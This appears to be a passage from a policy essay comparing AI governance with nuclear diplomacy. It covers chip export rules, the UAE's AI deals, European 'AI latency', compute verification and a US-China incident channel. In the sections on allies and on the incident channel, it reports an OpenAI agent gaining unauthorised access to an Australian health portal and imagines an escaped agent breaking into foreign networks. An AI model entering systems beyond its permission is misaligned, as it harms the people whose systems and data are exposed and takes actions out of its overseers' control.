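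American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so Washington has at least as much leverage over its allies' AI as it had over South Korea's reactors. It came closest to using this leverage systematically in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule, required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country. Its exceptions divided countries into three tiers. The limits below come from Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* and Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls*.

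| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners | Few restrictions |
| Second | Most of the world, including the United Arab Emirates | 50,000 chips per country, or 100,000 after an agreement with Washington. Companies that met strict security rules could get up to 320,000. Small orders did not count |
| Third | China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes | Banned |

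An alliance with the United States was neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to be in the first tier and trusted with unlimited chips. Going by the names in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the tier included only 12 of the other 31 members of NATO. Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states were in the second tier. The first tier also included neutral Ireland and Taiwan, which has no defence treaty with the United States.

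The bureau worried mainly about where the chips and models would go next. It wrote that exports carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the buyer had been vetted and the country was an ally with strong export controls. The caps would have done little to stop a second-tier country from building a frontier model. On the assumptions used earlier for a 100,000-chip cluster, one developer with all 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months.

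The rule never took effect in practice because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rescission on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*). The Trump administration planned to negotiate access country by country instead, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*.

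A formal replacement took another eighteen months. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That many chips would take more than a year to reach even the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

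The new rule abolishes the tiers, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, but data centres in allied countries now have to find out who ultimately owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to tell a supplier who those owners are, the supplier must assume the worst. The rule also covers chips already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre needs American permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit.

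The US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires licences for all advanced chips going to five more countries that it considers an unacceptable diversion risk, with an exemption for American-owned buyers, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The five are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which is an American treaty ally. Chip designers in Israel, one of Washington's closest partners, cannot qualify for the rule's "authorized" status and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

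The United States does restrain its allies, but mostly to keep them from helping China. In the 1970s, by contrast, it wanted South Korea to stop its own nuclear weapons programme. The 2026 rule does not stop a French or Japanese company from training the largest model it can afford for its own customers.

This kind of restraint is also harder to enforce than the nuclear kind. When Washington wanted to stop South Korea's reprocessing plant, the alternative suppliers were friendly governments that it could persuade. An ally that loses access to Nvidia's chips today might turn to Huawei, and the Chinese government has no reason to help Washington.

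### The Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has bargained with the United States over both nuclear technology and AI. It hosts American forces, but the two countries have no mutual defence treaty. In a 2009 agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, and in return it could buy American nuclear technology. A rival can be fairly relaxed about the UAE's power reactors, because the country has given up the enrichment and reprocessing plants that would give it the option of building nuclear weapons.

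Its AI bargain is almost the reverse. The Emirates wants the chips themselves, and Washington's main condition has been that it distance itself from China. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had Chinese investments and used Huawei equipment, which worried American officials and members of Congress. It sold the investments and promised to phase out the equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that both governments had helped arrange.

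In May 2025, two days after the bureau announced the end of the diffusion rule, Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus there. At the 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s cited earlier, and ignoring cooling, 5 gigawatts could power nearly four million H100s. That is more than seventy times the basic cap the Emirates would have faced under the rule. American companies are to run much of the campus. That November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's much faster GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

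Technology could reach China from such a site in several ways. Someone could ship the chips onward, a Chinese company could rent them through a front, or spies could copy the weights of an American model running there. Customs checks and counts of the chips on site help with the first, and the 2026 rule targets the second. Preventing the third depends on guards, software and staff, and counting chips would not reveal the theft because they would all still be there. A promise not to enrich uranium is easier for inspectors to verify, because any enrichment plant they found would break it.

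Another condition has little to do with leakage. Tom's Hardware reports that recent licences required the Emirates to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent on their own. This may be good business for the United States, but it doesn't make the chips in Abu Dhabi any harder to steal. Washington would presumably have set a different condition if it had seen the campus as a potential weapons plant.

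It is unclear how the 2026 rule changes the Emirates' position. Holland & Knight lists the Emirates as facing a new licence requirement, except for transactions involving only preapproved companies, while several other law firms name only the five countries above. The Emirates had already needed licences since 2023. If Holland & Knight describes the exception correctly, approved companies may find it easier to buy chips than before, which would suggest that American officials now trust particular companies more than they trust the country.

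### What would an AI umbrella promise?

No government is known to have offered an AI guarantee comparable to the nuclear umbrella. Such a guarantee could take several forms that would address different fears.

A protector could promise to retaliate if a rival used AI to attack its ally. Existing alliances cover much of this, because they apply whatever tools the attacker uses. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its mutual defence clause. But AI may lead to more attacks and make it harder to prove who was behind them, and a hesitant protector could use that doubt as a reason to do nothing.

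A promise to share AI would be more novel than the nuclear umbrella, which can protect an ally that has no access to warheads. An ally gets no benefit from an American model it cannot use, so a worthwhile guarantee would have to specify which models the ally could use, how soon after release and with how much computing power. It would also have to hold during disputes over tariffs or territory. The reported American order that cut non-Americans off from Anthropic's best models in 2026 made no exception for allies.

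The closest nuclear parallel is reactor fuel. In 1974 the United States stopped signing new contracts to enrich uranium for foreign customers, because its plants were fully booked. Brazil, which had been counting on American fuel, agreed the next year to buy reactors, enrichment and reprocessing technology from West Germany. The unreliable American supply had given Brazil a reason, or at least a good excuse, to acquire technology that can make bomb material.

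### Europe's insurance against an ally

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe’s AI Strategy*, propose that Europe acquire "AI latency", the ability to produce a "good enough" replacement for foreign models quickly in a crisis. They think Europe cannot afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models, and they cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But relying entirely on foreign models would leave Europe with nothing if it lost access to them.

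Willing countries would start without waiting for the whole continent to agree. Each would need some national base, such as the developer Mistral in France or the AI Security Institute in Britain. Together they would run a permanent programme to distil and adapt open-weight models, like Singapore's SEA-LION, which built its models on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. They would also share data and computing power, train engineers in every stage of building a model, and practise switching public services from one supplier to another. Finally, they would agree in advance on what counts as a crisis.

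Ward-Jackson and McBride call for an equivalent of NATO's Article 5 that would commit countries to build a model in a crisis. Their examples of a crisis are sudden export restrictions, diverging regulation and the loss of online access to models in critical sectors. The United States could cause any of these without meaning Europe any military harm. Article 5 commits allies to help a member that has been attacked, whereas this commitment would quite possibly take effect because NATO's most powerful member had cut the others off.

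They take Japan's plutonium as their clearest example of latency. But Japan could build something that Washington has generally not wanted it to have, while their proposal for Europe would let it replace something that Washington wants to sell. American companies would dislike losing the customers, but the American government would have little reason to fear a European model half a year behind the best, so Europe could not win many concessions by threatening to build one. It would, however, be less vulnerable to American threats to withhold models, because it could manage without them.

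The value of this insurance depends on how much Europe trusts the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance of an American cut-off that would cost Europe €200 billion, and that a reserve capability would prevent half the damage. The reserve is then worth €5 billion a year. If a believable American guarantee lowered the chance to 1%, the reserve would be worth €1 billion a year. As with nuclear weapons, a guarantee reduces the need for a capability of one's own, but in this case the ally giving the guarantee is also the source of the danger.

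Hardware is a weak point in the proposal. European data centres run largely on American chips, and a US administration willing to cut off models could also block chip sales. Installed chips would keep working, so Europe could probably adapt an existing open-weight model, but it would have much more trouble expanding its computing capacity during the crisis.

Europeans are also debating nuclear latency. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, a study based on 42 interviews with American experts, describes vocal nuclear debates in Poland, Germany and the Nordic countries, and an "unprecedented crisis of confidence" in traditional security arrangements. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, ranks Germany and the Netherlands, with Japan, among the countries best placed to gain influence from nuclear latency. German and Dutch enrichment plants might make Russia more hesitant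 to attack. A reserve language model would not, though it could keep a hospital's software running after a dispute with Washington. The use of the word "latency" in both debates does not mean that Europe is preparing an AI weapon.

### An ally's accident

Allies can also fear what a protector might do by mistake. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that a very credible nuclear guarantee can alarm the country it protects, because the protector might drag the ally into a nuclear war the ally does not want. The ally may then keep its distance or build up its own forces.

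Australia had a much smaller scare in 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government health portal. Australia responded with an inquiry. OpenAI is a private company and the agent was not part of any American state programme, so the case is weak evidence of how Australia would react to a hostile act by a government.

The alliance probably affected what people suspected. Australia has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951 and was in the first tier of the diffusion rule. If the agent had belonged to a Chinese company, Australian officials would surely have asked early on whether Beijing was behind it. Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo as an extension of American power, and they might have asked the same about Washington if the portal had been in China.

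But trust in American intentions did not protect the portal, because the agent could get in without anyone in Washington intending it. Australia needed to know what the agent had done and whether OpenAI could prevent a repeat, but its defence treaty gave it no right to inspect the company's systems.

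## Can commercial openness replace inspections?

An IAEA inspector can enter a declared enrichment plant, take samples and compare what is there with what the government reported. No foreign official has that right at an American or Chinese data centre. But AI companies reveal much that nuclear programmes never did, including their products, prices, test scores and building sites. If rivals can learn enough from this, inspections may not be necessary.

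### What inspectors can establish

Under nuclear safeguards, a country that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons first tells the IAEA what nuclear facilities it has, how they work and how much nuclear material each one holds. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors check them by weighing, counting and sampling it. Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved it.

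Inspectors look for a gap in the accounts, which they call material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, even when nothing has been diverted, because measurements have errors. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, about the planned output of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and the standard error of its annual account is 1% of that, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of catching a diversion, while wrongly accusing an honest operator only 5% of the time, the diversion would have to be about 3.3 standard errors, or 263 kg. The IAEA counts 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so annual accounts alone would reliably reveal only a diversion large enough for about 33 bombs. Inspectors at large plants therefore check the accounts much more often and rely heavily on cameras and seals.

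Accounts also cannot cover material that a government never declared. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the IAEA's members agreed on the Additional Protocol, which is voluntary and gives inspectors wider access. A government that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, its research on the fuel cycle and the factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. Iran applied the protocol under the 2015 deal but stopped in February 2021, so inspectors had already had less access to its programme for four years when the bombing began.

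Even this access cannot show what a government intends. A country with a secret weapons effort risks discovery at every inspection. If, for illustration, 30% of such countries and 98% of harmless ones would get through several years of inspections without a serious problem, a clean record should lower a rival's suspicion of a secret effort from 10% to about 3%. But a government that only wants the option of a bomb later can obey every rule, then leave the treaty on three months' notice. If 95% of those governments would also get a clean record, that record should lower a rival's suspicion of hedging from 10% to just 9.7%.

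Governments have still found inspections worthwhile. According to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception*, West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage. But the officials recognised that inspections would let Moscow check that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb, which would give Moscow less reason to attack.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

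Inspectors need to see enough to detect cheating, but the host will refuse inspections that would also expose secrets it values more than the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard this conflict is to resolve.

The first property is distinguishability, which depends on whether military and civilian versions look alike, whether they are developed in the same way and deployed in the same places, and how quickly one could be converted into the other. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more closely inspectors have to look. The second property is integration, which is high if the technology is cheap and has many uses across the economy and the armed forces. Inspecting a highly integrated technology can expose many other things that depend on it.

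Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because the same plant can make material for reactors and bombs. An American official wrote in 1967 that intelligence could often locate nuclear facilities, but that outsiders usually could not tell what went on in them without inspections. Governments therefore needed intrusive inspections, and they could accept them because the inspections gave away few secrets. Nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector in a power station learns almost nothing about the host's tanks or aircraft.

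To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 weapons technologies. Five changed enough over time to count twice, making 29 episodes.

| Military and civilian versions | Uses | Episodes | Episodes with agreed limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Few | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970 |
| Hard to tell apart | Few | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to tell apart | Many | 16 | 16, including 3 where victors imposed them on defeated countries | Warships |
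| Hard to tell apart | Many | 5 | 1, with no means of verification | Cyber weapons |

They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

When the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The Americans wanted to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still stood on open launch pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles. Better satellites also improved American intelligence, but Vaynman and Volpe found that, in a 1971 estimate, American analysts attributed the improvement to differences between the rockets themselves.

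Vaynman and Volpe's theory had no failures in 29 attempts, which deserves some suspicion because they graded the technologies themselves and knew which ones had treaties. They gave chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same grades, rating both as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they put chemistry in the group where inspections should be possible and biology in the group where they should not. The theory fits both cases, since chemical weapons have a treaty with intrusive inspections and biological weapons do not, but the grades alone would not have predicted the difference.

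AI is not among the 24 technologies because Vaynman and Volpe left out anything that improves weapons without being a weapon. In the appendix, they quickly grade some excluded technologies and rate semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used. They warn that including such cases would overstate the theory's success, since governments had little reason to limit these technologies anyway.

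Vaynman and Volpe forecast that AI will fall in the worst group of technologies for arms control, which they call the "dead zone". The clues to a military purpose would be inside the software, so inspectors would have to examine it. Armed forces and companies will use AI for so many things that examining one system could reveal weaknesses in many others. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe reject an "IAEA for AI" for this reason.

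Michael Horowitz, one of that volume's editors, and Lauren Kahn make a broader criticism in a 2025 AI Frontiers article, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The NPT divides the world into a few countries that may have nuclear weapons and many that promise not to. This division works partly because hardly anyone needs highly enriched uranium. Most countries would be much harder to persuade to give up AI, which their hospitals and banks already use.

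The chemical weapons treaty suggests that the forecast for AI is a little too gloomy. Chemical companies supply much of the economy, and they pressed for limits on inspections to protect their valuable trade secrets, but governments still agreed to intrusive inspections. Military secrecy is probably the harder problem for AI, because armies had few uses for chemical weapons but hope to use AI in almost everything they do.

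### Checking the chips without seeing the model

Some researchers think technology can reduce the conflict between checking and spying. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare every training run above a certain size. A verification system could work roughly like this:

1. The developer declares its chips and the training run it plans.
2. A security feature in each chip, or a device attached to it, records the chip's work and signs the record so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
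3. The developer gives inspectors a hash of the full record, a short code that would change if anyone edited the record but does not reveal its contents.
4. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random. A computer that both sides trust, inside the developer's building, repeats those calculations and reports only whether the results match.

Inspectors check parts of the record without seeing the model or its training data. If a fraction f of the record is false and they check n parts, their chance of finding at least one false part is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For example, if 1% of the record is false, checking 300 parts gives them a 95% chance.

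This would work only for declared chips, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden ones. Small rounding differences can stop an honest rerun from matching exactly, so inspectors would have to allow some slack, which a cheat could exploit. Someone would also have to build a computer that both American and Chinese officials trusted. The records could show how large a training run was, but not what its owner wanted the model for.

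Verification technology is immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six approaches, which use security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers, but says that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the technologies they need. Nvidia's H100 chip can already prove what software it is running, but this feature was designed mainly to protect customers' data in rented data centres. A government that owns the chips can take them apart, and it has far more reason to try than a cloud company does.

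In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that recent research measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. But he calls it conjecture that frontier computing could be monitored without exposing secrets to a hostile state. Even if each report disclosed only compliance, a long series of them could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite pictures and hiring data, or store it until it had better AI to analyse it.

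Daley argues that this could set off a vicious circle. A government that fears such leaks provides less data, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. The rival asks for more access, and the government becomes more afraid of spying. Better analysis helps the rival both detect cheating and spy, so a better monitoring system could make an agreement harder to reach.

Officials would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but both numbers reflected political judgements about risk rather than seismology. That year's treaty did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspectors.

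Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods for monitoring a full test ban before governments agreed to one. Daley wants a similar effort for AI, but in short cycles that could begin before any treaty. That seems sensible, since most of the engineering could proceed while the two governments disagreed about what to limit. Neither government could yet rely on such methods to check the other's largest training run.

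### What customers and investors can see

Until such a system exists, a rival has to make do with what companies reveal for their own reasons.

| Source | What it shows about capability | What it shows about military use or intent |
|---|---|---|
| Public models | What the released version can do | Almost nothing |
| Independent tests | How released models compare on particular skills | Very little, because a skill can serve attack or defence |
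| Open weights | What the model can do, including after further training | Very little, because any army can download them |
| Company filings | Spending, sales and sometimes plans | Large military customers, in some cases |
| Visible construction | Approximate size and timing | Little, unless the site is military |

Together, these sources give a fairly good picture of commercial AI, with far more detail than the public ever had about Soviet missiles. They are much less useful for learning how armed forces use it.

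A company listed on an American stock exchange publishes audited accounts, so foreign officials can see how much it spends on data centres and whether customers are paying for them. This helps them assess one of the more suspicious signs, a huge cluster with no obvious customers. The company must also disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, though it doesn't necessarily have to name the customer. But a $200 million defence contract, even if the government paid it all in one year, would be only 1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, so a reader of the accounts might never learn of it. Unlisted companies such as OpenAI disclose even less.

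Open weights are different because publishing them gives the rival the model as well as information about it, so no country can monopolize that model. In the earlier bargaining example, publication makes the coming shift in power smaller, which weakens the case for a preventive war. But a developer can publish one model while keeping a better one private, and criminals can also download the published model.

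In their chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to stay fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have strong economic reasons to publicise them. They add that a visible commercial industry could hide military work, which could make rivals more suspicious.

The Space Shuttle was a similar case. The Americans presented it as a civilian spacecraft, and few military projects have had so much publicity. But a spacecraft that can meet a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets feared that the Shuttle could attack their satellites or drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, they frequently asked to include it in the ban. The Americans insisted that they would not use it as a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this. The Shuttle later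 carried secret military payloads, though it never attacked anything. The Soviets were therefore right that it had military uses but wrong about the ones they feared most, and they could not have determined from the publicity which of their suspicions were correct.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest deliberately making military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. In what they call an "AI cartel," leading countries and companies could agree that military systems would use separate hardware, isolated networks or a technical mark that civilian systems lack. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid losing access to valuable markets. Moving missiles into silos similarly made them easier to tell apart from civilian rockets, though countries did not do it to reassure their enemies.

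This idea is weak because a mark identifies only the systems whose owner has chosen to mark them. A country planning a surprise could mark its ordinary military models and run the dangerous one on an unmarked commercial cluster. Separate hardware would be more convincing if armies had other reasons to want it, such as protection against spies, but it would cost more than renting computing power from a cloud company such as Amazon.

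### Does private ownership reassure?

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in games that anyone could watch online. DeepMind, the Google-owned London laboratory that built AlphaGo, had already explained in *Nature* how the program worked. The project was private, civilian and about as open as a company is likely to be.

In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to study how China's armed forces reacted to AlphaGo. The thesis uses the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining cases that the event should not have affected. Researchers weight these cases so that the combination closely follows the real trend before the event, and any later gap between the two is the estimated effect. Xiao found that military publications on AI rose significantly after AlphaGo,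 and calls the event a "Sputnik moment" for China.

Patell and Guest base their point about Chinese military writers on this research. AlphaGo's openness showed those writers what AI could do, but they still treated it as American power even though it was privately owned. The fact that its makers worked in London does not seem to have changed their view either.

The estimate holds only if AlphaGo did not affect the comparison cases and nothing else drew Chinese officers to AI at the same time. Interest in machine learning was growing everywhere in 2016. Publishing articles also costs much less than building weapons. Even so, the estimate is better evidence than most claims about how rivals see AI companies, because it measures a change in what a foreign military did.

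Chinese observers now have more evidence of ties between American companies and the state than in 2016. Patell and Guest note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all won Pentagon awards. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* adds that a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA) joined OpenAI's board. It also describes reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and says Anthropic had placed engineers at the agency.

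Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon in early 2026 seems to offer China only limited reassurance. It showed that an American company could say no to its own armed forces, but the company's two red lines, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, did not cover hacking Chinese networks. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts concluded that Washington would not let a company's values override national security once AI became important enough.

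The Chinese state already has more control over companies. It can influence them through the Communist Party, security reviews, rules on registering models, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that it gives Beijing little reason to seize a laboratory. A takeover could also drive away the researchers and entrepreneurs who make the laboratory valuable. An American official could not safely assume that the Chinese army would be unable to use a company's models just because the company is privately owned.

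The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories have been deeply involved in China's military industry. The Pentagon evidently disagrees about Alibaba and Baidu, which it put on its list of Chinese military companies. Some of the apparent difference between China and the United States may reflect how much each country publishes. American contracts appear in press releases, and American reporters write about the NSA. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that its model was running in a top-secret government system, where officials were testing whether it would reveal nuclear secrets. Because the United States is more open, a count of known military ties would probably be higher there even if China had just as many.

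Private ownership is therefore weak evidence in either country, and a change in the state's control would be more informative. The Cairo Review expects the United States to increase its control in stages, starting with reporting and testing, then requiring permission for some training runs or releases, and later directing computing power and running classified development inside companies. If Washington reached the last stage, Chinese officials would have good reason to look more closely at what the companies were building.

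But they should not assume the worst, because a government might take the same steps to prevent accidents or theft. The Cairo Review warns that each country may mistake the other's growing control over its laboratories for preparation for war, which seems quite likely. American officials who want to inspect a dangerous model before its release may have no foreign enemy in mind, but Beijing will see security agencies moving into an AI company.

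### When a clearer view makes a race more dangerous

More openness can make a race more dangerous even if the information rivals see is accurate. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models countries racing to deploy a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. Each country can improve its chance of winning by putting less effort into safety. The model compares races in which each country's capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to that country, or public.

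When countries reveal their capabilities and discover that they are far apart, they compete less, because the leader has room to be careful and the laggard has little hope of catching up. But if they discover that they are close, they cut safety drastically to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of victory.

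Some invented numbers illustrate the result. Suppose that half of all races are close and half are not.

| Type of race | Risk of disaster if capabilities are private | Risk if public and far apart | Risk if public and close | Average risk if public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less decisive | 10% | 4% | 14% | 9% |
| Highly decisive | 15% | 6% | 34% | 20% |

Publishing everyone's capabilities lowers the average risk slightly in the first race and raises it in the second. In both races, openness lowers risk if one side is far ahead and raises it if the two sides are close.

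Published models suggest the United States and China are only months apart in AI. If their leaders expect gradual gains from AI, they can probably share more information without making the race much more dangerous. But if they believe the winner will dominate the world, each new test showing a narrow gap could encourage them to skip safety work. Kreps's case for following the race through published evaluations is therefore stronger if leaders do not think a small lead will be decisive.

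The result comes from a formal model, and nobody has tested it on a real AI race. The model also concerns disasters that follow from neglecting safety, so it does not show whether openness makes an attack on a rival more or less likely. But the result is a useful warning against assuming that more information must calm everyone down. Daley notes that verification faces a related difficulty, because a country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to join a system that would warn its rival in time to respond.

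### What governments and companies tried in 2026

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same (ANI, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*). Such evaluators could improve on public tests if they can examine unreleased models and see how each company uses them.

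A foreign government would want to know who chooses the evaluators, what they may publish and whether they can still examine a model once it is in a classified system. IAEA inspectors come from many countries and report to a board that includes both the United States and China. An evaluator who was invited by Anthropic and must keep its secrets might reassure American customers but do little to reassure the Chinese government.

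Tests by the American government could even make Beijing more suspicious. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies give the government access to a new model for 30 days before its release, with classified tests. This voluntary arrangement may well catch dangerous flaws, but it also makes the government an early user of the model. Unlike the IAEA, which has no army that could use what its inspectors find, the American government includes an agency whose job is to break into foreign networks.

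On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. If the auditors' reports became public, foreigners could find them useful, especially the unflattering ones, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures. But an audit confirming that a company's controls worked would not show what the company would do if the president asked for its help against China.

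The arrangement with Beijing came four days earlier, after Trump's summit with Xi. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The United States said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while China said only that it valued Washington's use of the term.

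The two names for the dialogue fit an older disagreement about what the two countries are competing for, though they may reflect only Trump's taste in titles. A dialogue about superintelligence suggests talks on the most extreme systems, while a dialogue about AI could easily include chip controls and access to models, which Chinese officials complain about most. The two governments may later find that they agreed to discuss different subjects.

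The incident channel could be useful even if they never settle this. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised event that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Both could see the value of that without trusting each other's intentions. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as an OpenAI agent got into Australia's health portal, an early message from Washington could stop Beijing from treating it as an attack.

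This is close to what Vaynman and Volpe recommend for technologies that nobody can inspect. They suggest that governments focus more on how others behave and less on limiting what others possess. A government can observe a break-in without examining anyone's source code. But, as Vaynman and Volpe admit, the government can respond only after the damage is done.

A message through the channel would also have to be believable, because a country that had attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident. Washington might have to hand over the agent's records, explain how the agent had escaped and show that the company had shut it down. Those records could reveal how the model worked or which other networks it had entered. Officials would then face the same conflict between proof and secrecy during a crisis, with only hours to resolve it.

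The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November. Before the summit, The Cairo Review expected the dialogue to be more useful for managing crises than for controlling AI. It also saw a risk that each side would only repeat its principles, with Washington refusing to let governance become a means of technology transfer and Beijing refusing to let safety become a means of containment. Such meetings would be easy to hold and would reveal very little. A more encouraging sign would be for one government to use the channel to report a failure by one of its own companies before the other government found out.
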